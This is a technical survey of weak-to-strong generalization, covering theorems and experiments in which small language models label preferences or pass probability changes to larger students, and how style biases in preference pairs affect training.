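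The student inherits the teacher's error in full in the directions it has learned. In the other directions, the bound on inherited error is multiplied by $4\delta^2$, where $\delta$ is a number below 0.5 that sets the cutoff between learned and unlearned directions. If $\delta$ is 0.1, the bound is multiplied by 0.04. A student can outperform its teacher if the task depends on only a few directions, because it can learn those and stop training before it picks up the teacher's errors in the rest. In simulations by Wu and colleagues, the student did best partway through training.

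For language models, this suggests that a small teacher's consistent habits transfer more easily than its isolated mistakes. A preference for long answers affects many labels in the same way, so a student would probably learn it early, whereas random mislabelling has no such pattern. The student could also learn a trait that the researcher wants, such as a preference for varied vocabulary, in this way. If it learned both preferences at the same stage, stopping training early wouldn't separate the wanted one from the unwanted one.

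Wu and colleagues also found that if part of the correct answer depends on features the teacher lacks, a student trained on the teacher's labels does worse than one trained on correct labels, even with unlimited data. But their student starts with all its weights at zero and learns only from the teacher, while a language model already has knowledge from pre-training.

Moniri and Hassani (2025), in *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, used small neural networks to analyse a pre-trained student. The student learned an easy part of the task from its teacher and kept from its pre-training a hard part that the teacher couldn't learn at all. This setup is closer to a 7B teacher and a 13B student. The larger model may keep story ideas that the smaller one would never produce, as long as training doesn't overwrite them.

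Moniri and Hassani also studied linear models with a penalty on large weights. A model fits noise if the penalty is too small and loses real patterns if it is too large. They proved that if the teacher's penalty is at or above the best value, a student trained with the same kind of penalty can never outperform the teacher. The student can reduce noise that the teacher has fit, but it can't restore patterns that the teacher has lost. By analogy, imitating a teacher that has lost much of its variety would be a poor way to restore variety in the student.

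More data doesn't reduce systematic error either. In the straight-line example, extra labels would only give the student a more precise estimate of the wrong intercept. Yamamoto and Wainwright (2026), in *Residual-as-Teacher*, proved that for one broad class of models, imitating a biased teacher leaves an error that doesn't shrink as the amount of data grows.

One proposed alternative is to fit the teacher to the student's errors on examples with known answers, use it to predict the student's errors on new examples, correct the student and repeat. The student then learns about as fast as it could with any method, despite the teacher's bias. But this requires some correct answers, so researchers could use it for a behavioural trait only if they could say how much of the trait each response should have.

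### Confident labels and varied text

One result seems to conflict with the aim of making a student more varied. Xu, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition*, extended the misfit theorem to classifiers. The original proof doesn't cover them, because blending the probabilities of two softmax classifiers doesn't generally give another classifier of the same kind. Xu and colleagues avoid this problem by averaging over the random variation in how teacher and student are trained. Their inequality is

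$$L_{\text{student}} \le L_{\text{teacher}} - R + H + \varepsilon$$

The two losses $L$ are cross-entropies, the loss used in SFT, measured against the correct labels. $R$ measures how unlikely the student's predictions are according to the teacher, and $H$ is the entropy of the student's predictions, which is low when the student is confident. Xu and colleagues conclude that lower entropy makes it easier for the student to outperform its teacher.

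The remainder, $\varepsilon$, disappears if the student matches a certain average over possible teachers instead of one particular teacher. To approximate this average, Xu and colleagues trained several copies of a teacher on separate data and averaged their predictions. Students trained on the averaged predictions had lower losses, mainly because random variation between the teachers cancelled out. Averaging wouldn't remove a bias that all the copies share.

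The conclusion about entropy is weaker than it looks, because $R$ and $H$ change together. $R - H$ is the KL divergence between student and teacher, which grows when the student becomes more or less confident than the teacher. If the teacher gives two labels probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, the divergence is 0.12 for a student at 0.9 and 0.1, and 0.09 for a student at 0.5 and 0.5, although the second student's entropy is higher than the teacher's. Which student does better depends on $\varepsilon$, so the inequality alone doesn't show that a more confident student does better.

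The experimental results are also mixed. Xu and colleagues tested a loss from Burns and colleagues that trains the student partly on its own most likely answers, which makes the student more confident. This loss gave higher accuracy than ordinary cross-entropy for all six combinations of teacher and student on helpfulness data, but for only one on harmlessness data.

Confidence about a label is also different from a lack of variety in text. A judge can be 99% sure that one story has a more varied vocabulary than another, and its labels can then train a writer to vary its vocabulary more. The experiments by Xu and colleagues all involved confidence about labels, because the student only had to choose between two.

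When the student writes text, each token is a label, so low entropy at every token means less variety, which can conflict with the goal of diverse output. But an open-ended prompt has no single correct token, and the best student for such a prompt is as uncertain as the target. Suppose the target is a fair die. A student that answers 3 half the time and each other face a tenth of the time has lower entropy than one that gives all six faces equally often (1.50 against 1.79 nats), but its loss against the target is higher (2.03 against 1.79).

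### Traits with no correct amount

Condition C1 requires a correct set of weights, $\theta^*$, but a trait such as the number of bold headings has no correct amount. One way to adapt the model is to score a trait by how far a model's weights extend in some direction. Moving the student a distance $\lambda$ along $v$ then changes its score from $s_0$ to

$$s_0 + \lambda\,(s_c - s_r)$$

where $s_c$ and $s_r$ are the scores of the two teachers, with their weights scaled to length 1. The score rises whenever the chosen teacher has more of the trait, whatever the student's own errors are, and nothing stops it from rising too far. This matches the direction of the effects in the bold-section experiment.

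The same formula applies to unintended habits, such as writing longer or more agreeable answers. Geng and colleagues' jailbreak results only partly fit the formula, because the student's resistance to jailbreaks fell in every run.

Variety across responses doesn't fit the formula, because it can fall again if training goes too far. The misfit theorem might cover variety where a target distribution exists, such as people's answers to a survey question, but fiction has no such target. For the survey question, the error would be the squared distance between the model's answer probabilities and people's. A student that met the theorem's assumptions would end up closer to the human answers than its teacher was, so if the teacher's answers were too varied, the student's could be less varied.

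These models also don't cover text generation, because their teachers only label inputs that come from elsewhere. Most of the theorems also assume that the student's features stay fixed and only the weights on them change. Wu and colleagues defend this assumption with earlier evidence that fine-tuning a language model behaves approximately like a linear method, but Moniri and Hassani point out that Burns and colleagues got substantially larger gains when training also changed the features. The assumption may suit a short LoRA run, like the one for the 13B student, better than a full fine-tune.

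Geng and colleagues' experiments with 21 datasets partly test their theorem. The theorem predicts that a larger difference between the teachers produces a larger gain, other things being equal. The language model's results fit this prediction only until they levelled off. The theorem also doesn't obviously explain why pairs from two teachers much better than the student should do harm.

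## Experiments in which the small model supplies labels or probabilities

Like the teachers in these theorems, a small language model can supply labels or probabilities for responses that come from elsewhere, instead of writing the responses. In several experiments on helpfulness, labels from very small models worked about as well as human labels. There is less evidence for other traits. Labels transferred fairness and robustness to some extent, but not privacy.

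### The OpenAI experiments of 2023

This work follows the design of Burns and colleagues, who fine-tuned a small base model on correct labels, had it label new examples, and trained a larger base model on those labels. The models came from the GPT-4 family, and the largest used ten million times as much pre-training compute as the smallest.

| Task | Performance gap recovered (PGR) |
|---|---|
| 22 language classification tasks | Above 0.2 even with very weak teachers, often above 0.5 for the largest students |
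| Chess puzzles | Near 0 with the smallest teachers, up to about 0.4 when teacher and student were close in size |
| Reward modelling for ChatGPT | About 0.1, almost never above 0.2 |

Reward modelling, in which a model predicts which of two responses people preferred, is the task closest to preference training, and it gave the worst results. When the student was much larger than the teacher, its accuracy rose and then fell during the first pass through the data, because it began to learn the teacher's errors. First training the student on the responses without the preferences raised the PGR by 0.1 to 0.2. These results are now mainly of historical interest, since Wen and colleagues' AI agents recovered nearly all of the gap on a similar task.

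Burns and colleagues also tested which errors a student copies. When they flipped labels at random, the student became far more accurate than its labels. The student barely improved on its teacher when they built the teacher from a subset of the student's own features, which let the student reproduce the teacher's errors exactly. In the most extreme test, they added the teacher's answer to every prompt and asked the student for its own answer. The average performance gap recovered (PGR) fell from about 0.2 to 0.002.

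Copying the teacher's errors is a failure if the aim is accuracy, but it could be a success if the aim is to pass on one of the teacher's consistent preferences. Larger students may be less likely to pick up a teacher's less regular habits, since they agreed with their teachers' errors less often than smaller students trained on the same kind of labels.

### A labeller with 125 million parameters

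Tao and Li (2025), in *Your Weak LLM Is Secretly a Strong Teacher for Alignment*, went beyond reward models by measuring the text that students wrote. They used a public Anthropic dataset in which people had chosen the more helpful or harmless of two responses. They trained OPT-125M, a 2022 model, on half of the data with SFT and then DPO. To label the other half, they calculated each response's reward from the small model's probabilities before and after DPO, and marked the higher-reward response as chosen.

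Each student then went through SFT on the chosen responses and DPO on the pairs. A second copy of each student trained on the same pairs with human labels. A separate reward model scored the students' responses.

| Student | Small model's labels | Human labels |
|---|---|---|
| OPT 1.3B | 4.84 | 4.63 |
| OPT 2.7B | 5.59 | 5.39 |
| OPT 6.7B | 6.65 | 6.19 |
| OPT 13B | 6.91 | 6.69 |
| Gemma 7B | 7.49 | 7.28 |
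| Mistral 7B | 7.90 | 7.19 |
| Llama 2 7B | 8.52 | 8.20 |

The small model's labels seem to have been about as good as human labels, although Tao and Li conclude that they can be better. Over five other random splits of the data, the 1.3B student averaged 4.81 with the small model's labels and 4.67 with human labels, with variances of 0.12 and 0.14. The standard error of the difference is about 0.23, so the gap of 0.14 could easily be due to chance. When GPT-4 compared responses to 100 prompts, the two kinds of student also won about equally often.

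The labeller's size made little difference. The 1.3B student scored 4.84, 4.78 and 4.91 with labels from models of 125M, 1.3B and 8B parameters. It scored 4.52 with labels from GPT-4, but GPT-4 worked from written instructions and hadn't been trained on the human choices.

The 125M model agreed with people on only 60.6% of pairs. To find out why its labels still worked, Tao and Li trained the 1.3B student separately on the labels that matched people's choices and on those that contradicted them. They then did the same with human labels that they had randomly flipped to the same error rate.

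| Pairs used | Small model's labels | Human labels with random errors |
|---|---|---|
| All | 4.84 | 3.91 |
| Only labels that match people's | 4.78 | 4.57 |
| Only labels that contradict people's | 4.01 | 1.53 |

The student scored about 2.2 before any training, so even labels that always contradicted people improved it. The small model mostly made mistakes when the two responses were of similar quality. In the pairs where it contradicted people, its chosen response scored 0.36 below the rejected one on average. Across all the human-labelled data, the chosen response scored about 1.5 above the rejected one, so flipping a label at random usually trained the student towards a much worse response. Some of the improvement probably also came from SFT, since even the wrongly chosen responses were better than the untrained student's.

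A diversity labeller could therefore make many mistakes without doing much harm, as long as they are on pairs that are nearly tied. Traits that a program can count, such as distinct words or bold headings, don't need a labeller. A small model would be useful for judgments such as whether two stories have the same plot, which the NoveltyBench classifier already makes.

A labeller can also favour certain kinds of answer more than people do. In three of the five disagreements that Tao and Li print, the small model chose a clearly longer answer than people did. Five selected examples don't establish a bias towards length, but comparing the average lengths of chosen and rejected responses would be an easy way to check for one.

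### Weighting labels by confidence

If a small model errs mainly on close pairs, those pairs should count for less. Afzali, Jeon and Brbić (2026), in *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger*, replaced the small model's last layer with one that gives each response a score, $s$, and multiplied each pair's DPO loss by

$$C = 2\,\big(\sigma(s_w - s_l) - 0.5\big)$$

where $s_w$ and $s_l$ are the scores of the chosen and rejected responses. Two responses with equal scores get a weight of 0. A difference of 1 gives a weight of 0.46, and a difference of 3 gives 0.91. Since $\sigma(s_w - s_l)$ is the small model's probability that its choice is right, a soft label of 0.8 becomes a weight of 0.6.

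The student scored 70.3% when its labeller was trained on 20% of the human labels, compared with 69.7% for ordinary DPO on all of them. The score is the percentage of prompts on which a reward model scores the student's response higher than the response of a copy trained only with SFT. Each experiment was run once, so the 0.6-point lead is weak evidence. Results across eight combinations of dataset and model are better evidence. With 30% of the human labels, the weighted method beat DPO on the full set in seven of the eight, by 1.0 to 12.3 points, and lost the other by 2.0.

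Each student went through SFT on the responses its labels marked as chosen, so students trained on human labels and students trained on the small model's labels had different SFT copies. If the scoring compared each student with its own SFT copy, a worse copy would make the later gain look larger.

The comparison with unweighted labels may also be too favourable to Afzali and colleagues' method. They report that their OPT-125M labeller was right on 63.8% of pairs, against 52.1% for one trained by Tao and Li's method. But the rule they print for the older method compares the raw probabilities of the two responses without dividing by those of the reference model, and raw probability tends to favour short responses. Tao and Li found that their own labeller and one with a scoring layer produced almost equally good students (4.84 and 4.86).

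The advantage was also smaller for larger students, at least in the Qwen family. On the Anthropic data, the weighted method beat human labels by 9.9 points with a 1.5B student and by 1.8 points with a 14B student. Afzali and colleagues point out that stronger students have less room to improve on their SFT copies.

A researcher could weight pairs by a trait in the same way, for example by how much more varied the chosen story is than the rejected one. Deshpande and colleagues used a hard cut-off instead. In all six of Afzali and colleagues' comparisons, weighting every pair worked better than keeping only the most confident 30% or 40%. Weighting by a diversity score might therefore make better use of the pairs that Deshpande and colleagues discarded, if those pairs also passed the checks on quality and length.

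### Testing the student on other data

A student that has learned a labeller's preferences on one dataset may not apply them elsewhere. Le, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested this with reward models in *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*. A 1B Llama model labelled pairs for an 8B Llama model, and a 1.7B Qwen model did the same for another 8B student. In each run, they trained the student on one of six datasets, three about helpfulness and three about harmlessness, and tested it on all three of the same kind. The table gives the student's accuracy minus the teacher's, in percentage points, for four of the twelve ordinary training runs.

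| Student | Training data | Same dataset | Other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | Anthropic Helpful | +3.1 | +4.6 (HelpSteer3), +5.0 (UltraFeedback) |
| Llama 8B | UltraFeedback | +1.7 | +5.8 (HelpSteer3), +0.6 (Anthropic Helpful) |
| Llama 8B | Anthropic Harmless | +3.1 | +2.0 (PKU-SafeRLHF), 0.0 (RAIL) |
| Qwen 8B | HelpSteer3 | −3.1 | 0.0 (Anthropic Helpful), +0.2 (UltraFeedback) |

A student's gain over its teacher on the training dataset was a poor predictor of its gain on other datasets. The third student beat its teacher by 3.1 points on its training dataset but showed no improvement on RAIL. On average over all twelve runs, however, the student's lead was 1.2 points on the training dataset and 2.4 points on the others. Teachers also lose accuracy on unfamiliar data, so a student can get worse there and still increase its lead.

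On unfamiliar data, the students fell an average of 6.4 points short of the strong ceiling, compared with 1.0 on familiar data. Le and colleagues attribute only 1.15 of the 6.4 points to the weak labels, because much of the difficulty remained when they trained the students on correct labels.

They reduced the problem by penalising the student when its internal representation of a response moved away from that of a frozen copy of the original model. In the second run in the table, the penalty raised the gain on Anthropic Helpful from 0.6 to 4.4 points. The penalty didn't always help. A Qwen student trained with it on HelpSteer3 did 2.6 points worse than its teacher on Anthropic Helpful.

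The experiment also shows that PGR can be misleading when the teacher and ceiling are nearly equal in accuracy. One student trained on PKU-SafeRLHF had a PGR of 15.4 but was slightly less accurate than its teacher on Anthropic Harmless.

All of this concerns judging responses, but the same question applies to writing them, because the 13B student's only clear gain in diversity was on its training task.

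### Fairness, robustness and privacy

*Generalizing Trust* (Pawelczyk, Sun and colleagues, 2025) is the most systematic test of traits other than ordinary accuracy. It studied four properties, using Pythia 14M to label data for Pythia 410M. The larger model learned from classification labels rather than preferences for three of the properties, and from text for the fourth, privacy.

- **Fairness.** The model predicts whether a person in US census data earns more than $50,000. Unfairness is the difference between the shares of men and women for whom it predicts a high income.
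- **Robustness to unfamiliar text.** The model judges whether a sentence is positive or negative after a change of style, such as a rewrite in Shakespearean English.
- **Robustness to adversarial text.** The model classifies sentences that contain small changes designed to cause mistakes.
- **Privacy.** An attacker gives the model the start of an email from its training data, and the score is the share of the remaining text that the model reproduces.

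To make a model fairer, they added a penalty to its loss, the average of $\lambda\,(a_i - \bar{a})\,f(x_i)$. Here $a_i$ records the person's sex as 0 or 1, $\bar{a}$ is its average, and $f(x_i)$ is the model's prediction. The penalty is $\lambda$ times the covariance between sex and prediction, which is zero when the two are unrelated. For the other properties, they added random noise to the word embeddings, included adversarial examples in training, or trained with differential privacy, which limits how much any one example can affect the model.

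They compared three arrangements. In the first, neither model had this extra training. In the second, only the teacher had it, and the student learned from the teacher's labels in the ordinary way. In the third, both models had it. The table shows whether the student surpassed its teacher on each property.

| Extra training | Fairness | Unfamiliar text | Adversarial text | Privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
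| Neither model | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Teacher only | No | Yes | No | No |
| Teacher and student | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

The bottom row is the hardest to interpret, although it looks like the best evidence for transfer. The student in that row was trained directly for the property, so it might have improved just as much with labels from an ordinary teacher. Pawelczyk and colleagues don't report that control.

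The middle row shows the effect of the labels alone. On unfamiliar text, the teacher was right 72% of the time and the student 75%. The student also beat its teacher when neither had extra training, so its lead may only show that larger models cope better with odd phrasing. Extra training raised the teacher's accuracy on adversarial text from 71% to 78%. A student trained on that teacher's labels became more robust than a student with an ordinary teacher, but less robust than the teacher itself. Fairness also passed through the labels. A fairer teacher produced a fairer student, though the student was no fairer than its teacher.

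When both models had extra training, unfairness fell by as much as 3 percentage points, or 60%, and accuracy fell by no more than 1.5 points. The gain in adversarial robustness was less reliable and disappeared when a 70M teacher replaced the 14M one.

The results for privacy were different. After extra training, an attacker could extract 14% of the text from the teacher, down from 18%, but the share for its student only fell from 45% to 44%. Training the student with differential privacy as well lowered its share to 26%, still well above the teacher's. This is because privacy, in this sense, depends on what a model memorises from its own training data. The student trained on different emails from the teacher, and the teacher's outputs couldn't stop it from memorising them.

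This suggests that a student learns a trait from labels most easily when the trait changes the labels themselves, although it can sometimes acquire a trait from data that show no sign of it. Fairness is an encouraging precedent for variety across responses, because both are properties of a whole set of outputs. But the student learned fairness by imitating the teacher's answer to each input, which DPO on preference pairs doesn't train it to do.

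### Copying a change in probabilities

A small model's probabilities carry more information than its labels because they show how much preference training changed the likelihood of each response. In *Weak-to-Strong Preference Optimization*, Zhu, He and colleagues (2025) train a larger model to reproduce these changes.

Their method starts from the DPO reward, $\beta \log \frac{\tau_1(y \mid x)}{\tau_0(y \mid x)}$, where $\tau_0$ is the small model before preference training and $\tau_1$ the same model afterwards. Now suppose that a student maximises this reward while staying close to its own starting point, with strength $\lambda$ instead of $\beta$. Putting the reward into the formula for the best model gives

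$$\pi(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\left(\frac{\tau_1(y \mid x)}{\tau_0(y \mid x)}\right)^{1/\gamma}, \qquad \gamma = \frac{\lambda}{\beta}$$

Taking logarithms and leaving out the $Z(x)$ term turns this into a target for each response, and the loss is the squared distance from the target, divided by the response's length:

$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{|y|}\left(\gamma \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} - \log \frac{\tau_1(y \mid x)}{\tau_0(y \mid x)}\right)^2$$

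The method treats each response as a separate training example, so it doesn't need pairs. Zhu and colleagues report that even the rejected responses from a preference dataset work.

Take a response of 50 tokens. Preference training has raised the small model's log probability for it from −94 to −90, a change of +4. The student starts at −80. The target depends on $\gamma$:

| $\gamma$ | Change required of the student | Target log probability |
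|---|---|---|
| 2 | +2 | −78 |
| 1 | +4 | −76 |
| 0.5 | +8 | −72 |
| 0.1 | +40 | −40 |

With $\gamma$ at 0.5, the loss starts at $4^2/50 = 0.32$. It falls to 0.08 when the student reaches −76 and to 0 at −72. Unlike the DPO loss, it then rises if the student goes further, reaching 0.08 again at −68.

The stopping point can still be extreme. With $\gamma$ at 0.1, the student must raise its average probability per token from about 0.20 to 0.45. If the small model's log probability had risen by more than 8, the target log probability would be above 0, meaning a probability greater than 1. The omitted $Z(x)$ term would prevent this by making the probabilities of all responses add up to 1. The term has no effect when $\gamma$ is 1 and both models start with the same distribution, but it can be large when $\gamma$ is small.

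### How much the student amplifies

In their first experiment, Zhu and colleagues transferred a trait unrelated to accuracy. They trained Qwen2 1.5B by reinforcement learning to write news summaries with a length of 20 to 30, then trained the 7B base model to copy the change. The student stayed within the range about as reliably as a 7B model trained directly on the length reward, and more reliably at low temperatures. A 0.5B teacher also worked. The experiment is close to the case of interest because a smaller teacher passed a behavioural trait to a larger student of the same family. Unlike output diversity, though, length and the number of bold headings are properties of a single response.

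To test general helpfulness, Zhu and colleagues trained a 1.5B teacher with DPO on UltraFeedback, then used the resulting change in that model to train a 7B student. On Arena-Hard, where a judge model compares responses with those of a fixed competitor, the teacher's win rate rose from 2.4% to 4.0% and the student's from 39.7% to 49.6%. Training the 7B model with DPO on the same data instead left it at 39.3%. They describe the result as amplification because the student gained 9.9 points and the teacher only 1.6.

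Percentage points exaggerate the difference, because a model that wins 2% of comparisons needs a large improvement to win 4%. The odds of winning (wins divided by losses) are a fairer measure. The last two columns of the table are calculated from the published win rates.

| Models and benchmark | Teacher's win rate | Student's win rate | Teacher's odds multiplied by | Student's odds multiplied by |
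|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruct, Arena-Hard | 2.4% to 4.0% | 39.7% to 49.6% | 1.7 | 1.5 |
| Instruct, AlpacaEval 2 | 5.3% to 8.9% | 30.7% to 47.0% | 1.7 | 2.0 |
| Base, Arena-Hard | 0.9% to 2.6% | 5.3% to 29.0% | 2.9 | 7.3 |
| Base, AlpacaEval 2 | 4.2% to 5.6% | 11.5% to 26.8% | 1.4 | 2.8 |

On this measure, the most prominent result shows no amplification, but the other three show amplification. The effect is much larger for base models that had only been through SFT.

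Part of it comes from $\gamma$. In their dialogue experiment, Zhu and colleagues used 0.1, which sets the student's target at ten times the teacher's change. With $\gamma$ at 1, the student's behaviour stayed close to the teacher's. They leave open why amplification improves quality rather than damaging it. One clue is that DPO did not measurably improve a 0.5B teacher, yet the 7B student that copied its change still scored 45.0% on Arena-Hard. The small model may have learned a useful preference but lacked the capability to apply it in its own responses.

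The student's accuracy on knowledge and maths tests stayed about the same, but its answers may have become longer. The AlpacaEval 2 figures in the table are adjusted for length. The instruct student's adjusted win rate rose from 30.7% before training to 47.0% after, while its unadjusted win rate rose more, from 28.3% to 48.3%.

### Guiding the larger model as it writes

The same pair of small models can steer a larger one without any training. Zhou, Liu and colleagues, in *Weak-to-Strong Search*, have the large model write in short chunks and use the small models to decide which drafts to continue:

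1. The large model starts several drafts, for example four.
2. It writes several continuations of each draft, for example four continuations of five tokens, which makes 16 candidates.
3. The small models score each candidate by $\log \tau_1 - \log \tau_0$ for the text so far.
4. The program keeps the four best candidates and repeats the process until the drafts are complete, then returns the one with the highest score.

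The small models only read finished text, so their vocabulary can differ from the large model's. The method also works with models available only through a paid service. Zhou and colleagues guided several models with a public 7B model and its untuned version. On AlpacaEval 2, the win rate of Llama 3 70B rose from 34.4% to 37.9% and that of GPT-3.5 from 16.0% to 20.1%, although the small models won only about 10% of comparisons.

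These gains are smaller than those of Zhu and colleagues, but the models and teachers differ, so the figures don't show which method is better. Search needs no training, but it multiplies the computation for every response, and the large model goes back to its old behaviour when the search stops. Search can also only produce responses that the large model would sometimes write by itself.

### What these methods would need to increase diversity

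Both methods need a small model whose output has become more varied and a copy from before the change. Deshpande and colleagues produced such a pair when they trained Olmo-2 7B on its own stories. A researcher could use the two versions to train or guide Olmo-2 13B and compare the result with the 13B student that learned from preference pairs. Neither method would have to be modified much for variety within a story.

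Variety across responses is harder. Suppose a prompt has two possible plots, and training has moved the small model's probabilities for them from 0.8 and 0.2 to 0.7 and 0.3. The table applies Zhu and colleagues' formula, including $Z(x)$, to different students.

| Student's starting probabilities | $\gamma$ | Student's final probabilities | Effective number of plots |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8, 0.2 | 1 | 0.70, 0.30 | 1.47 to 1.72 |
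| 0.8, 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.58, 0.42 | 1.47 to 1.95 |
| 0.8, 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.02, 0.98 | 1.47 to 1.04 |
| 0.2, 0.8 | 1 | 0.13, 0.87 | 1.47 to 1.29 |

A student with the same favourite plot as its teacher becomes as varied as the teacher when $\gamma$ is 1, and more varied than the teacher with moderate amplification. Strong amplification replaces one favourite with another. In the last row, the student started with the opposite favourite, so the change that made the teacher more varied makes the student less varied. A researcher would therefore have to check that the two models have similar favourites, and choose $\gamma$ by measuring the student's diversity instead of its win rate. The training data would also need both common and rare responses to each prompt, because the student has to learn to make the common ones less likely as well as the rare ones more likely.

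Another problem is that search always returns the highest-scoring draft. In the example, the rarer plot has the higher score. If the large model writes 16 complete drafts, there is a 97% chance that at least one uses that plot, and the search will then pick it. Ten searches would therefore give ten stories with much the same plot. Choosing among the drafts at random, but giving higher-scoring drafts better odds, would avoid this.

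Zhu and colleagues targeted summary length and helpfulness, while Zhou and colleagues targeted positive film reviews, good summaries and helpfulness. Neither method was originally meant to increase diversity, and it is unclear whether anyone has since adapted either one to do so.

### Similarity between teacher and student

The results of Goel and colleagues and the misfit theorem both suggest that a student gains more accuracy from a teacher that differs from it. The tests by Burns and colleagues with artificial errors also suggest this, since the student gained least when it could imitate the teacher perfectly.

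Whether two models belong to the same family is a poor measure of this similarity. Relative to human labels, Tao and Li's OPT-125M labels worked as well for Llama, Mistral and Gemma students as for OPT students. A more informative measure is how often two models disagree on the same examples.

The relationship may be different for diversity. A student can correct a teacher's wrong answer using what it has already learned, but it has learned nothing comparable about how varied its stories should be. If the small model is used to identify common plots, or to pass on a change in its own probabilities, the student benefits when the two models repeat themselves in the same ways. So the best labeller for accuracy could be a poor choice for diversity, even for the same student.

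## Biases carried over from the models that write the pairs

When one model writes every chosen response and another writes every rejected one, the student can lower its loss by learning to distinguish the two models' responses, even by features unrelated to quality.

In *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues calculated how easily a stylistic habit can reveal which response in a pair is labeled as preferred. They also found that pairs from two fixed models improved student models much less than pairs from many models. Two other groups reached different conclusions about whether such pairs made Olmo 3 7B, a released model, more likely to give in when users object to its answers.

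### How a style feature gives away the label

Take a feature that a response either has or lacks, such as a bulleted list. Let $p_c$ be the share of the chosen writer's responses that have it, and $p_r$ the share for the rejected writer. Now guess which response in each pair is the chosen one by looking only at this feature, tossing a coin when both responses have it or neither does. Curci and colleagues prove that the best such rule has an accuracy of

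$$\tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,|p_c - p_r|$$

Suppose the model that writes the chosen responses uses lists 90% of the time and the model that writes the rejected ones uses them 30% of the time. A rule that picks the response with a list, and guesses at random when both or neither have one, will identify the chosen response with an accuracy of 0.5 + 0.5 × (0.9 − 0.3) = 0.8.

| Which response has a list | Share of pairs | Correct guesses |
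|---|---|---|
| Only the chosen one | 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63 | 0.63 |
| Only the rejected one | 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.03 | 0 |
| Both | 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27 | 0.135 |
| Neither | 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.07 | 0.035 |
| Total | 1 | 0.80 |

More data doesn't remove this bias, because the gap between 0.9 and 0.3 comes from the two writers. About 630 of 1,000 pairs favour lists and 30 count against them, and in 100,000 pairs this becomes about 63,000 and 3,000. Random labelling errors cancel out as a dataset grows, but here nearly every new pair that differs in lists favours them.

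The formula doesn't require the two models to write independently, although Curci and colleagues assume they do. Pairs in which both responses have the feature add equally to $p_c$ and $p_r$, so they drop out of the difference. The formula therefore also applies to the story experiment of Deshpande and colleagues, where one model wrote both drafts and saw the first while writing the second. There, $p_c$ is the feature's rate in second drafts and $p_r$ is its rate in first drafts. The rewriting prompt banned openings such as "Once upon", so a story's opening probably revealed its label in many pairs.

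The formula does not distinguish between wanted and unwanted features. A researcher who wants varied vocabulary needs a large gap on that trait and a gap near zero on everything else.

Averages over a whole dataset can hide differences in style between the chosen and rejected writers. Suppose the chosen writer uses lists in 90% of maths answers and 30% of coding answers, while the rejected writer uses them in 30% and 90%. With equal numbers of maths and coding prompts, both writers use lists 60% of the time, so list use alone predicts the writer with 50% accuracy, no better than chance. But the student also receives the prompt, and list use combined with the type of prompt predicts the writer with 80% accuracy.

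Using several pairs of models to write the responses replaces the fixed gap with an average. If half the data has a gap of 0.6 and the other half, written by two different models, has a gap of −0.4, the average gap is 0.1 and the accuracy falls to 0.55. This works only if the pairs of models vary within each kind of prompt. It also fails for features that generally correlate with quality. If better models tend to write longer answers, data from a large pool of models will still favor length.

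### Students trained on single pairs

To test this, Curci and colleagues started from the preference data for Olmo-2 1B, in which many models wrote the responses and a judge model ranked them. They kept the prompts, had two Qwen3 models rewrite every response, and always marked the larger model's response as chosen. Each student trained for 1,000 steps of 128 pairs. The table shows changes in the average score on seven benchmarks, in percentage points.

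| Student | Original pairs | Qwen3 4B over 0.6B |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 1.5B | +3.18 | +0.15 |
| Gemma 2 2B | +3.83 | +1.64 |
| Qwen1.5 4B | +2.64 | −1.02 |
| Qwen1.5 7B | +1.14 | −2.99 |
| Mistral 7B | +0.52 | −0.71 |
| Aya 23 8B | +1.77 | +0.76 |

Every student did better with the original pairs. In the last three rows, both models that wrote the pairs were smaller than the student, although Qwen3 is newer than any of the students' model families.

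They then repeated the experiment with four more pairs of writers and added a seventh student, the SFT version of Olmo-2 1B. The Olmo developers had designed the prompts for this model. The original data raised its average on four benchmarks by 4.80 points, while the five single pairs lowered it by an average of 0.14 points. The middle column below averages the published results for the four students that trained on every pair (the first three in the table above and Mistral 7B).

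| Pairs | Chosen response longer | Average change, four students | Change, Olmo-2 1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 55% | +2.5 | +4.8 |
| Qwen3 4B over 0.6B | 82% | 0.0 | +0.5 |
| Qwen3 32B over 0.6B | 81% | +0.1 | +0.7 |
| Gemma 2 27B over 9B | 87% | +0.5 | −0.5 |
| Olmo-2 7B over 1B | 48% | +0.5 | −0.9 |
| Olmo-2 32B over 1B | 44% | +0.9 | −0.4 |

Length can't be the whole explanation. The Olmo-2 writers' chosen and rejected responses were about equally long, yet students gained much less from them on average than from the original data. The Olmo-2 student got worse with both Olmo-2 pairs, so sharing a model family with the writers didn't help.

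Curci and colleagues tested formatting by giving a simple classifier eleven style features of answers to GSM8K maths problems, such as bold text, numbered lists and a box around the final answer. They measured how often it ranked a random chosen response above a random rejected one, where guessing gives 50%. It scored 83% when two Olmo-2 models wrote the responses and 100% for a second pair of models that they picked as an extreme case. They report no score for the original data, and maths answers contain more fixed formatting than most text, so these figures don't show how much worse single pairs of models are in general.

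The students' results also suggest that they learned a shortcut. During training, they ranked the chosen response above the rejected one about 27% more often with single pairs than with the original data, but their benchmark scores rose less. A larger difference in quality would also make pairs easier to rank, but it should have helped on the benchmarks too. The evidence that style is the cause is still indirect, because nobody removed the style differences and retrained the students.

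### Better results with Olmo 3

These results conflict with those of Geng and colleagues, whose 8B student improved as much with pairs from two small Qwen models as with standard data from many models. They also conflict with *Olmo 3*, which compared several kinds of preference data on a 7B student before building the final dataset.

| Preference data | Average of nine benchmarks | IFEval | AlpacaEval 2 |
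|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51.9 | 83.2 | 23.8 |
| Olmo 2 data, many models and a judge | 55.5 | 84.5 | 35.2 |
| Newer models, GPT-4.1 as judge | 55.4 | 80.8 | 47.5 |
| Same, always including weak models | 56.3 | 81.9 | 44.4 |
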